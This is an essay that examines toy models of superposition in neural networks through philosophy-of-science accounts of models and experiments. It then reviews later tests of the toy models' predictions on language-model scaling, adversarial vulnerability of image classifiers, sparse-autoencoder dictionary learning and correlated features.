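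Knuuttila thinks it may be impossible to drop a mathematical model's assumptions one at a time. Researchers who use toy networks can also avoid this difficulty for some assumptions. Elhage and colleagues could remove the ReLU, make one feature rarer or add a third feature, then retrain and see whether the result still held. But they couldn't remove the linear step h = Wx, for example, because a feature would then have no single direction to measure.

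Knuuttila also holds that the equations, diagrams or materials scientists use to build a model affect its results, and that scientists can't always separate these effects from those of the thing they are studying. Even scale models have this problem. Knuuttila cites the philosopher Max Black, who noted that changing only an object's size can upset the balance of factors at work in it.

Redwood Research met something similar when it replicated the phase diagrams, which looked quite different with other activation functions. Knuuttila would expect this if the activation function is only a tool for building the toy network. But language models have activation functions too, so the difference could equally be a fact about neural networks. An ecologist can replace Volterra's equations with a simulation and still be studying the same fish, but a researcher who replaces the ReLU is studying a different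 kind of network. The account fits this practice only partly, because it is hard here to separate the means of representation from the thing under study.

Results-orientedness fits this practice worst. It means starting from the output one wants and building a system that produces it, as Tobin did when he set out to reproduce Friedman's timing. Elhage and colleagues chose conditions that favored superposition, but training could still have produced a network that stored only five features in five dimensions.

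Modelers of the kind Knuuttila describes also reuse equations from other fields. Elhage and colleagues borrowed from other fields too, though mostly to interpret what training had produced. When the number of dimensions per stored feature levelled off at 1/2, they compared the plateau to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which an electrical property of a thin layer of electrons stays fixed at certain fractions while the magnetic field changes. They called the resemblance very vague. Knuuttila says that modelers also want unexpected results, and the plateau was one, so the account partly fits this case.

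The clearest case of learning by manipulation is the experiment where Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer until the pentagon collapsed. Even the runs that got stuck in the worse arrangement were useful, because they showed where the two loss curves cross. Nobody could have learned this from a single finished network, so concrete manipulability fits well. In Knuuttila's examples, though, the modeller changes the relations in the model directly, as when an ecologist adds fishing to Volterra's equations. Elhage and colleagues changed the data and left training to change the weights.

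Knuuttila's account of distributed justification fits the support for conclusions about toy networks, but only partly fits the support for conclusions about language models. The conclusions about toy networks rest on several independent pieces of work, including outside replications and McGrath's exact solution. Those about language models had much less support in 2022. The triangulation Knuuttila describes also includes observations of the phenomenon itself, and Elhage and colleagues could offer only a comparison with what people had already noticed about polysemantic neurons.

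### The repressilator

Knuuttila's main example of why a model's medium matters is the repressilator, which the biologists Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built in 2000. Even single-celled organisms keep daily rhythms, which biologists had modeled since the early 1960s as feedback among genes, using ideas from physics and engineering. But according to Knuuttila, nobody had directly confirmed that such a feedback loop could run in a living cell.

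The repressilator is a ring of three genes, each of which makes a protein that blocks the next. When the first gene is active, its protein blocks the second, so the third becomes active and its protein blocks the first. As the first gene's protein decays, the second gene recovers and blocks the third. The ring can't settle with some genes on and others off, because the number of genes is odd.

Elowitz and Leibler began with equations. For each gene, let m be the amount of messenger RNA, the working copy from which the cell makes protein, and let p be the amount of protein. In suitable units, if gene j blocks gene i,

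dmᵢ/dt = −mᵢ + α/(1 + pⱼˢ) + α₀

dpᵢ/dt = −β(pᵢ − mᵢ)

Here α is the rate at which an unblocked gene makes RNA, and α₀ is the rate of leakage when the gene is fully blocked. The exponent s determines how sharply blocking increases as the protein accumulates, and β is the ratio of the protein's decay rate to the RNA's.

These equations produce a rhythm only for some values. In the simplest case, with no leakage and β = 1, the amounts settle to constant values whenever s = 1, however large α is. If s = 2, they settle when α is below about 4.2 and oscillate forever when it is above. Elowitz and Leibler used computer simulations to explore which values would work. They found that the genes should be strongly active when free and tightly shut off when blocked, and chose the parts of their circuit accordingly.

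They then put the three genes into *E. coli* bacteria, along with a fluorescent protein that made the rhythm visible under a microscope. Most of the biochemical quantities were unknown, so they could not tell from the equations whether the circuit would work. It did oscillate, which Elowitz later described as "both reassuring and somewhat surprising". But the oscillations were noisy, and their timing and height varied from cell to cell. The researchers then simulated a version of the equations that included chance events, and the results suggested that such events were causing the variation.

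The bacteria were hard to adjust and their workings were hard to see, so other researchers built an electronic version in which three voltages represent the three proteins. Its design is the ring oscillator, an odd number of NOT gates connected in a ring, each of which outputs the opposite of its input. The repressilator's wiring diagram had originally come from this device. The electronic circuit kept a regular rhythm despite noise, and Buldú and colleagues got a population of such circuits to oscillate in step, which the bacteria had failed to do. But they could not explain the bacteria's failure, because they had no good way to relate the electronic quantities to the biochemical ones.

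None of these models represents a natural circuit, since the three genes don't occur together like this in nature. Knuuttila argues that researchers learned from them because each medium allowed something the others did not. Researchers could quickly try many values in the equations, but they had to build the loop in a living cell to show that it can run in one.

### Formula, toy network and language model

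Researchers who study superposition also work in several media.

| Medium | What researchers can set | What they can find out | What they can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for two features | Every weight, and how often features are active | The exact loss of any arrangement they think of | Whether training reaches that arrangement |
| Trained toy network | The number of features, their activity and the number of dimensions | Which arrangements training reaches | How many features a language model has, and how common they are |
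| Language model | The training text and the size, at great cost | How a network that people actually use behaves | Whether a list of its features is complete |

The formula plays the same role as the repressilator's equations. The toy network corresponds to the bacteria, because researchers train it to see whether something that works on paper also happens in practice. But it is nearly as easy to adjust as the electronic circuit, and researchers can inspect every weight. Synthetic biologists had to build two different objects to get these advantages.

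However, the bacteria showed more than a toy network can, because the three genes had to work amid everything else that goes on in a living cell. A toy network contains only the features and the task of copying them. A closer counterpart to the repressilator would be a working language model in which researchers had planted features of known sparsity and then found them in superposition.

Researchers who move from toy networks to language models face the same difficulty Buldú and colleagues had with their voltages. They know that two equally important features should share a dimension when each is active 10 percent of the time. To apply this to a language model, they need to know which of its features are comparable and how often each is active, and the toy network doesn't provide that information.

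### A model that is also a specimen

A toy network is a small neural network. Like a language model, it applies a nonlinear function and has weights set by training. Researchers can therefore treat it as a model of language models or as a specimen of trained networks, meaning an actual instance of what they want to study. Knuuttila's examples on paper don't offer this choice because, for instance, Volterra's equations describe fish populations but are not themselves a population of fish.

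The distinction matters because many philosophers think scientists can draw stronger conclusions from experiments than from models. Mary Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, gave two reasons, both from economics. The first is that an experiment uses the same materials as the world. An economist who pays volunteers to trade in a laboratory studies real people making real decisions, whereas a mathematical model of a market consists of symbols. Applying an experiment's results to the world is therefore easier to justify than applying a model's, though still not easy.

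Morgan's second reason is that experiments can confound scientists as well as surprise them. A model can surprise the economist who built it, but the economist knows what went into it and can in principle trace the result back to those ingredients. An experiment confounds when it produces a pattern that existing theory can't explain. For example, volunteers kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which standard theory predicts that they won't. Economists at first tried to remove such behavior by redesigning their experiments, and eventually accepted it as a phenomenon to explain. They could discover it only because the volunteers were free to act in ways the experimenters hadn't planned.

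Toy networks are like experiments on the first point, because training has some of the freedom that Morgan requires of volunteers. The designers don't set the final weights. On the second point toy networks are more like models, because the designers specified every step of the training arithmetic, and so far researchers have mostly been able to trace surprising results back to what they put in. Bhagat and colleagues did this for the network that Braun and colleagues had misread. On Morgan's terms, that network's low loss was a surprise, though other researchers had to explain it.

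Tracing a result back to its causes can still be difficult. Anyone can rerun the code and get another pentagon, but this doesn't explain why the features form one, and researchers still can't derive most of the shapes from the loss. *The Argument from Surprise* (Currie 2017) distinguishes between surprise that comes from new observations and surprise that comes from combining different parts of what we know. The pentagon seems to involve both. The model's builders knew all its components, but they had to train networks and look at the weights to find out what the components would do together.

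It is less clear that shared material is what matters. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter*, points out that a study using a computer simulation is an experiment on a material system, the computer. If so, a weather simulation that runs on the same chips as a language model shares its material, but nobody would study the simulation to learn about superposition.

Currie and Levy, in *Why Experiments Matter*, cite Parker in arguing that shared material is neither necessary nor sufficient for a powerful experiment. Being a predator, for instance, doesn't depend on what an animal is made of. They propose that scientists need to control the object they study and that the object should be a specimen, meaning a typical instance of the target in the respects the hypothesis is about. Scientists also need a reason to think it is typical, usually based on how they selected it.

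The account's main example is Isaac Newton's experiment on sunlight in the 1660s. Newton let a beam through a hole in a window shutter, split it into colors with a prism, and passed one part of the spectrum at a time through a second prism. Different parts bent by different amounts, so Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of different rays. The conclusion applied to sunlight in general because the light in his beam was no different from other sunlight.

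Researchers have more control over a toy network than Newton had over light. But they built the network to be much simpler than the ones people use, rather than selecting an existing one as Newton in effect selected a beam of sunlight. Whether this matters depends on the conclusion they want to draw.

One trained network that stores more features than it has dimensions is enough to show that this is possible, however untypical the network is. Toy networks in superposition are actual examples. Tobin's model of money and income proved less about what is possible, because it left open whether the economy it described could exist.

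Researchers need typical runs to show that training usually produces superposition when features are sparse. The phase diagram for two features is better evidence of this than the experiments that kept only the best run, but it covers only very small networks that copy their input.

A conclusion about language models requires a further assumption. The hypothesis is about networks whose features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, so a toy network is a typical instance only if language models have such features too. Researchers can't check this without already knowing a good deal about the features of language models, which is what they hoped to learn. This problem remains even though a toy network is made of weights and ReLUs.

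### What biologists do with organisms

Knuuttila's account may cover specimens, even though a specimen is a piece of the world and an artifact is something people make. Martín-Villuendas (2026), in *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, extends the account to living things. Laboratory animals such as fruit flies are products of both evolution and deliberate breeding. Martín-Villuendas adds that researchers can take over an existing thing instead of making an artifact from scratch, provided that they use it to settle a particular question and know how to work with it.

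Biologists study some organisms, such as fruit flies, because they expect the results to apply widely, and others because an unusual property makes a question easy to investigate. The physiologist August Krogh, for example, studied gas exchange in frogs because their skin is exceptionally permeable, without deciding beforehand how far the results would extend to other vertebrates. Researchers use toy networks for the second reason, because the networks' features are known, and have to find out separately which results apply elsewhere.

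Martín-Villuendas also argues that the representational view is a poor guide when scientists don't yet understand their target, because it requires them to say fairly precisely what they are trying to represent. Research on superposition fits this situation quite well. Elhage and colleagues began without a settled definition of a feature, let alone a list of features, and a toy network gave them something definite to investigate. This is a reason to build a toy network, but it doesn't help to decide whether the results hold in a language model.

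With this extension, the term "artifact" no longer distinguishes a toy network from its target. If researchers can turn anything into an artifact by using it to answer a question, a language model becomes one as soon as somebody studies its neurons. In *Bottoms Up*, Bechtle, Chall and colleagues (2022) raise a related worry that an overly permissive view of models in particle physics blurs the differences between stages of research. For toy networks, it is probably better to say that an object can be both an artifact and a specimen, and then to ask what each object is a specimen of.

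### The objection from the designers' aims

Elhage and colleagues had real networks in mind throughout. They wrote that their synthetic data should simulate what they believed were the important properties of features, and they called the toy networks "useful proxies" for studying the superposition they suspected in real ones. A defender of the representational account can therefore argue that the toy networks were designed from the start to represent real ones. On this view, Knuuttila describes how researchers work with a toy network but not why they built that particular one.

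Knuuttila could answer that the designers were using built-in knowledge. She rejects the idea that a model starts out unconnected to the world, because the question behind the model and the knowledge scientists used to build it already connect it. The sparse data fits this description because Elhage and colleagues based it partly on earlier research on vision and the statistics of natural images.

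This explains where the assumption came from, but it also partly supports the objection. The built-in knowledge that real features are sparse concerns the target, and it can justify conclusions about the target only if it is correct. If most features of text turned out to be active half the time, the results for rare features would still be true of toy networks but would have little bearing on language models. So built-in knowledge helps justify conclusions about the target, as accurate representation does in the representational account. The evidence for this knowledge is also uneven, since the designers had grounds to think that many features are sparse but no count showing that features outnumber dimensions.

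But they also trained networks on features that were always active, which they did not think was true of most real features. They needed this setting to show that the same network stops using superposition when features are common. Someone who wanted only an accurate picture of a language model would have had no reason to include it.

A second reply uses the distinction between internal and external representation. Each position in the input list represents a feature within the toy network, much as a road sign stored in a warehouse still means "dangerous turn" with no turn nearby. This explains how researchers can talk about features when the inputs are random numbers that describe no image or text. But it doesn't answer the objection, because calling the toy network a proxy is a claim about its external relation to real networks.

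The best reply is that the toy networks show superposition is possible. Knuuttila separates epistemic possibility, which covers anything that scientific knowledge doesn't rule out, from objective possibility, which covers what could really exist even if it never has. Before 2022, superposition in a trained network was an epistemic possibility, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it. They showed that it was objectively possible by producing it. Elowitz and Leibler established a possibility in the same way with their bacteria. The result doesn't depend on whether the toy network represents a language model, or even on whether real features are sparse. But on this result alone, superposition in any particular language model is still only an epistemic possibility.

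The designers' beliefs about real networks help them decide which possibilities are worth establishing, but are not part of the evidence for them. Researchers could train networks on endless kinds of artificial data and establish a possibility with each, but most would be uninteresting. Elhage and colleagues chose sparse data because they thought it was close to the real case.

Elhage and colleagues said the best way to test whether their toy networks were useful was to compare their predictions with observations of real networks, and they listed the toy networks' realism as an open question. They did not argue that their results must hold in language models because the toy networks represent those models. Knuuttila likewise recommends that scientists learn from a model first and justify any relation between the model and the world separately. She can therefore accept that the wish to represent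 real networks shaped the design. The objection is more of a problem for Sanches de Oliveira, who wants to explain models without mentioning representation at all, because it is hard to say why the designers made the data sparse without mentioning what they thought the data stood for.

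## Testing toy predictions on real networks

Since 2022, researchers have tested new predictions from the toy networks on language models and image classifiers.

### The case for generalizing in 2022

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy networks with real ones on four points, all about polysemantic neurons. These neurons form in the absolute-value network and in many real networks. The absolute-value network can contain both dedicated and polysemantic neurons, as real layers often do. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. The toy networks predict this if later layers detect rarer things, which seems likely, since a floppy ear is rarer in photographs than an edge. Finally, neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these layers may have to distinguish different,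 individually rare uses of the same token (a word or part of a word), such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

The researchers also noticed that many neurons in language models resemble some neurons in the absolute-value network, which have large weights for one feature and small weights for several others. These language model neurons have a clear meaning at their strongest activations and a mixture of meanings at weaker ones.

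The first two points are weak evidence for superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues describe networks, studied by Lecomte and colleagues, that had enough neurons to represent every feature separately but still developed polysemantic ones. Their random starting weights had assigned several features to the same neuron, and training did not separate them. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. The other two points are more specific, since they connect the amount of polysemanticity to how rare the features are. But nobody had measured how rare the features in those layers were, and the researchers proposed that they were rare only after learning which neurons were polysemantic.

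Elhage and colleagues had an intuition that superposition and the mix of dedicated and polysemantic neurons would carry over to real networks. They thought the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, might carry over too. They did not extend this intuition to the geometry seen in the toy models.

They also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, which nobody had yet observed. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input, so idle neurons use little compute and there is less to gain from making features share neurons. Many large language models now use this design, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction. In the closest experiment they describe, researchers split each neuron into several sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. This made neurons less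 polysemantic and improved accuracy, but random splits worked about as well as planned ones.

### Weight decay as a dial for superposition

The most ambitious attempt to connect the toy network to language models concerns how loss falls as the models get larger. The loss roughly follows a power law. The part that depends on size is proportional to 1/mᵃ, where m is the number of dimensions and a is a constant exponent. If a is 1, doubling the dimensions halves this part of the loss. If a is 0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many dimensions. In a 2025 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue that superposition explains the exponent.

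Liu, Liu and Gore used the copying network with equally important features, but made some features more common than others. If pᵢ is the activity of the i-th most common feature, then

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α

When α is 0, all features are equally common. When α is 1, the tenth feature is a tenth as common as the first. Each input had one active feature on average, and active features had values between 0 and 2.

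Liu, Liu and Gore controlled superposition with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With enough weight decay, features that do little to lower the loss end up with directions of almost zero length, and the network stores only about m features. They call this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, every feature keeps a direction of appreciable length, which they call strong superposition. Unlike varying sparsity, varying weight decay leaves the data unchanged, so the losses are comparable.

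The main sweep used networks with 1,000 features and covered 1,020 combinations of six dimension counts (from 10 to 100), 17 values of α (from 0 to 2) and ten weight decay settings.

Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features the network doesn't store. The square of an active feature's value averages 4/3, so if the network stores the m most common features and drops the rest, the loss is roughly

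L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ

If α is greater than 1 and n is much larger than m, this sum is proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so the exponent is α − 1. The loss depends directly on how common the leftover features are, and it follows a power law only if their frequencies do. The trained networks agreed well with this calculation.

Under strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 for every α up to about 1.5. Liu, Liu and Gore also trained larger networks, with 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions, on three frequency distributions. The exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, although only one of the distributions was a power law.

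### Why the loss falls as 1/m

When every feature has a direction, the loss comes mainly from interference between features. The squared error one feature causes on another is proportional to the squared overlap between their directions.

If two directions in m dimensions have length 1 and the second is random, we can measure their overlap by rotating the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halves the average squared overlap, and the loss falls with it.

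Trained directions aren't random, but no arrangement can do much better on average. For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap between different directions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, the lowest possible average squared overlap between feature directions is 0.0090, compared with 0.0100 for random directions. Training mostly changes how evenly the interference is spread. When features were about equally common, the squared overlaps varied much less in the trained networks than they would for random directions.

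The exponent rises when frequencies are very uneven. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that the most common features, about m²/2 of them, can keep their overlaps small, while the rest overlap more and account for most of the loss. Replacing m with m²/2 in the sum for weak superposition gives an exponent of 2(α − 1), close to what they measured for large α. They present this as a simplified picture because they could not solve the network exactly.

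The exponent of 1 doesn't depend on the unusual negative weight decay, since it also appeared in the wider networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*. Liu, Liu and Gore also varied the average number of active features from 1 to about 7, which changed the loss but not the exponent.

### Four families of language models

To apply this to language models, Liu, Liu and Gore chose to treat tokens as the features. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations, a list of m numbers, by an output matrix with one row for each token. This produces a score for each token, and the model gives a higher probability of coming next to tokens with higher scores. In this translation, which they call naive, n is the vocabulary size and each row of the matrix is a feature's direction.

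They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every row had a length well above zero, which they took as a sign of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, a value at which the toy network's loss exponent is about 1.

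They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

The constant L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, including the unpredictability of language itself. It could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, while C and a were the same for all. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1. The exponent calculated from published results on the Chinchilla models, another set of language models, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

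### Which finding tells explanations apart

If tokens are the features, a language model has more features than dimensions by design. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 dimensions. Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix, so the rows can't all be at right angles, whatever training does. Their nonzero lengths aren't much evidence of training's effect either, since an untrained matrix of random numbers also has nonzero rows.

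The overlaps are just as uninformative. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output matrix would pass this test. A better test would check whether the overlaps are more even than those of random directions, as they were in the toy networks with similar feature frequencies. But the rows of a language model's output matrix also reflect meaning. The rows for "cats" and "dogs", for example, may be similar because the two words can follow many of the same phrases. The matrix might therefore fail the better test for reasons the toy network leaves out.

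The loss exponent is more informative, because it could have been very different. Under weak superposition, a model with 50,000 tokens would store only the m most common ones, and with α equal to 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the size-dependent loss by about 18 percent. Under strong superposition the reduction should be about 50 percent, and the fitted exponent of 0.91 corresponds to 47 percent. If tokens are the right features, the measurements clearly fit strong superposition better than weak.

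An exponent of 1 doesn't distinguish strong superposition from an earlier theory that Liu, Liu and Gore mention, in which many parts of a network do the same job, each with its own random errors. Averaging m independent errors gives a squared error proportional to 1/m, so this theory also predicts an exponent of 1. Liu, Liu and Gore think it applies to networks with more capacity than they need and may be less relevant to language models, which is a reasonable argument against the rival theory.

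The larger models in a family usually have more layers as well as more dimensions, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that the layers must contribute to the loss in ways their toy network doesn't cover. They argue that the exponent would still be near 1 if the loss from depth were much smaller than the loss from width, or if it fell in a similar way. Their group studied depth separately in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), and Liu and Gore studied the coefficients of scaling laws, such as C, in a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026).

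A more distinctive prediction is that the loss due to limited width should disappear when the number of dimensions reaches the size of the vocabulary. With ordinary vocabularies this would take an enormous model. But some language models read text one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 values, so even a small model can have more dimensions than tokens. If widening such a model past that point still lowers its loss, the relevant features can't be tokens alone. Liu, Liu and Gore allow for this possibility, saying that the vocabulary may be only a lower limit on the number of independent things in language.

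Shi and colleagues point out that the study measured only the output matrix. Most interpretability research is about the earlier layers, where features would be things like "this text is in French" and nobody can simply read their directions from the weights. Liu, Liu and Gore could change the amount of superposition in the toy network and watch the exponent change, but they could only compare finished language models of different sizes.

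### Adversarial examples in the toy network

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network gets it wrong. A few small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a classifier mistake a truck for a car. Interference may explain these errors. Normal inputs activate few features at once, so the interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose false readings on one target add up.

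In the copying network, the effect of an attack on feature i before the ReLU can be calculated exactly. If the attacker may change the input by a total length λ, the best choice is to change each input in proportion to its overlap with feature i. When all directions have length 1, the squared change in the reading is

λ² Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² = λ²/Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the feature's dimensionality. A feature in a pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5, so its squared change is 2.5 times that of a feature with its own dimension.

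Elhage and colleagues tried attacks of this kind on trained networks, with λ set to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The calculation explains much of this. But the researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice, because there were other good explanations.

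They also trained networks on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, to see if it would reduce superposition. It did, but they needed attacks 80 percent as large as the inputs to eliminate superposition.

### Two tests that disagree

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using copying networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability when features formed antipodal pairs. Adversarial training lowered both. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than other networks with the same number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

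They then tested ResNet18, an image classifier, but could repeat only half of the experiment because they could not set the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared versions that other researchers had adversarially trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and measured how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct those activations. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

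They could think of no other reason for the difference, but one plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a classifier ignore fine detail in images. Its activations would then be simpler and should be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has ruled out other influences on this measure.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more dictionary entries than ordinary ones, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

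Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came to a different conclusion with another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but looked at how evenly the activity was spread over the entries. If pᵢ is now entry i's share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Under this measure, four entries with equal shares count as four features, and three entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 count as about 2.8. In toy networks, the measure closely followed the true amount of superposition.

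If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the number instead. In small image classifiers, adversarial training cut the number by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks but raised it by up to 100 percent on two-class tasks. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the number fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones.

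This counts against the simple claim that networks become robust by giving up features. It is weaker evidence against the claim that interference makes them vulnerable, because a network with spare dimensions can add features without making them overlap. Bereska and colleagues also warn that F is better for comparing networks than for counting features. Like Gorton and Lewis, they inferred superposition from sparse autoencoders, but the two groups got different results, so the disagreement may come as much from the measures as from the networks.

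### A test with known directions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoided sparse autoencoders by treating the classes as the features. An image classifier ends with a matrix that has one row for each class, so the researchers could read each class's direction from the weights. They could also control how crowded the classes were by putting a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before this matrix.

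The researchers began with synthetic data and a simple linear network. To turn class s into class t, the best attack pushes the activations along wₜ − wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weight matrix's rows for the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones. An attack designed for one network also fooled another 98 percent of the time when the two had learned nearly identical arrangements of the classes, but only 5 percent of the time when the arrangements were unrelated. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

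They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on photographs. For each successful attack, they compared the overlap of each class's row with wₜ − wₛ to the effect of the changed pixels on that class's score. They left out classes s and t, which would match automatically. For example, in one attack that turned a truck into a car, the score for "ship" rose and the score for "horse" fell, as expected from the overlaps. With ten classes, the average correlation between the overlaps and the effects was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

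This test is closer to the toy sweeps than the other tests on real images, because the researchers changed the number of dimensions and observed the effect. However, part of the high correlation follows from how the classifier computes each score, which is the product of a class's row and the bottleneck activations. With only two dimensions, an attack can move the activations in few ways, so a push toward class t tends to change the other scores in the predicted pattern. Such a narrow bottleneck is also unusual, and it lowered accuracy from 89 to 59 percent.

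Stevinson and colleagues therefore also trained vision transformers without a bottleneck. Increasing weight decay reduced the number of dimensions these networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between classes can therefore influence attacks in a more ordinary network, though mainly when training has confined the activations to few dimensions.

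According to Shi and colleagues, the image classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the bottleneck changed, whereas giving the classes more room had eliminated successful attacks on the synthetic network. So although interference between classes helps determine what attacks look like, these classifiers must have some other weakness too. It could be interference among features in earlier layers, or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim that it is necessary.

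### Dictionary learning as a consequence of the hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues mainly wanted a way to list all of a network's features, and adversarial examples were a side topic. They thought such a list could help establish that a model will never do certain harmful things. They saw three ways to deal with superposition: training networks without it, finding the overlapping directions in a trained network, or combining the two by training networks whose directions are easier to find.

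Most later work took the second route, which is called dictionary learning. In the toy network the activations are h = Wx, where x is sparse. If activations in a language model have the same form, then a researcher who collects many examples of h might be able to work out both W and x. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps:

z = ReLU(Vh + c)

h′ = Uz

The list z has more entries than h, and each column of U is a candidate feature direction. Training minimizes

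‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity so that only a few entries are active for any input. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best-known early success came in 2023, when Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model. They decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of the features were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

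By 2026 the results were more mixed. Shi and colleagues report that dictionary entries are useful in particular settings for detecting a concept and for changing what a model does. But they also describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the directions of sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score on such evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

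The method also assumes that every feature is a single direction, but some language models arrange days and months in circles, which may not fit that assumption. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations in the two dimensions of such a circle, the models' answers to questions about dates changed. A sparse autoencoder has to approximate the circle with several separate entries.

### Whether the tool's success confirms the toy

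Finding more directions than dimensions with dictionary learning is not by itself evidence for superposition, because researchers choose the number of dictionary entries. A sparse autoencoder with 4,000 entries can return 4,000 directions even if the network has only 400 features, for example by splitting one feature among several entries. People sometimes treat the success of dictionary learning as evidence for superposition because the hypothesis inspired the method and researchers found interpretable features with it.

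The count also depends on how one measures it. Bereska and colleagues found about 21,000 active entries for one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, but estimated 5,600 effective features using their entropy measure.

Finding interpretable directions doesn't establish that a network uses superposition either. Dictionary learning could also find meaningful directions in a network with polysemantic neurons but no superposition, and make its activations easier to read. If adding or removing a direction changes the model's behavior, that is better evidence that the network uses the direction. But as Shi and colleagues note, such experiments can support the linear representation hypothesis without establishing superposition.

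Stronger evidence would be more directions than dimensions, each with its own effect on the model's behavior. The directions would have to represent different properties of the input, to rule out one feature split into many. Researchers could then test predictions that are more specific to the toy networks. For example, rare features should overlap more than common ones of equal importance, and two overlapping features should interfere with each other when they occur together.

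The hypothesis could still be true even if dictionary learning failed. Shi and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who analyzed data with known sparse features and found that even the best possible sparse autoencoder recovered those features only if they were extremely sparse. A language model could therefore have many overlapping features that dictionary learning can't find.

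## When different data change the result

Most of the toy networks described so far learned from features that occur independently of one another. Words in real text are correlated, so a passage that mentions December is more likely than other passages to mention Christmas. If researchers vary only the sparsity of independent features, they won't find out what correlated features would do, even if they train thousands of networks.

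Elhage and colleagues wrote that correlation seemed "essential" for understanding superposition in the real world. They ran a few small experiments but said they were far from a comprehensive theory of features that differ from one another or occur together.

### Correlated features in the 2022 network

The researchers made features correlated by switching a set of them on or off together, while each active feature took its own random value. This imitates the way fur, ears and eyes appear together in photographs of animals. They also made anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature could be active at a time.

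When the network had to represent two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, it put the features in each pair at right angles. Features that always appear together would interfere every time if their directions overlapped, whereas sparse features from different pairs rarely appear together. When the features in each pair were anticorrelated, the network put them in opposite directions. They never appeared together, so they never canceled each other.

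Three correlated pairs are more crowded in two dimensions, and the network instead arranged them on a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Each member of a pair then raises the other's reading. This is the less harmful kind of error because the other feature is also active, so its reading should be above zero.

The preference for right angles was strong in a larger network that represented two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and the overlap was between the sets. If language models do the same, a researcher who looks only at text on one topic might be able to ignore superposition almost entirely.

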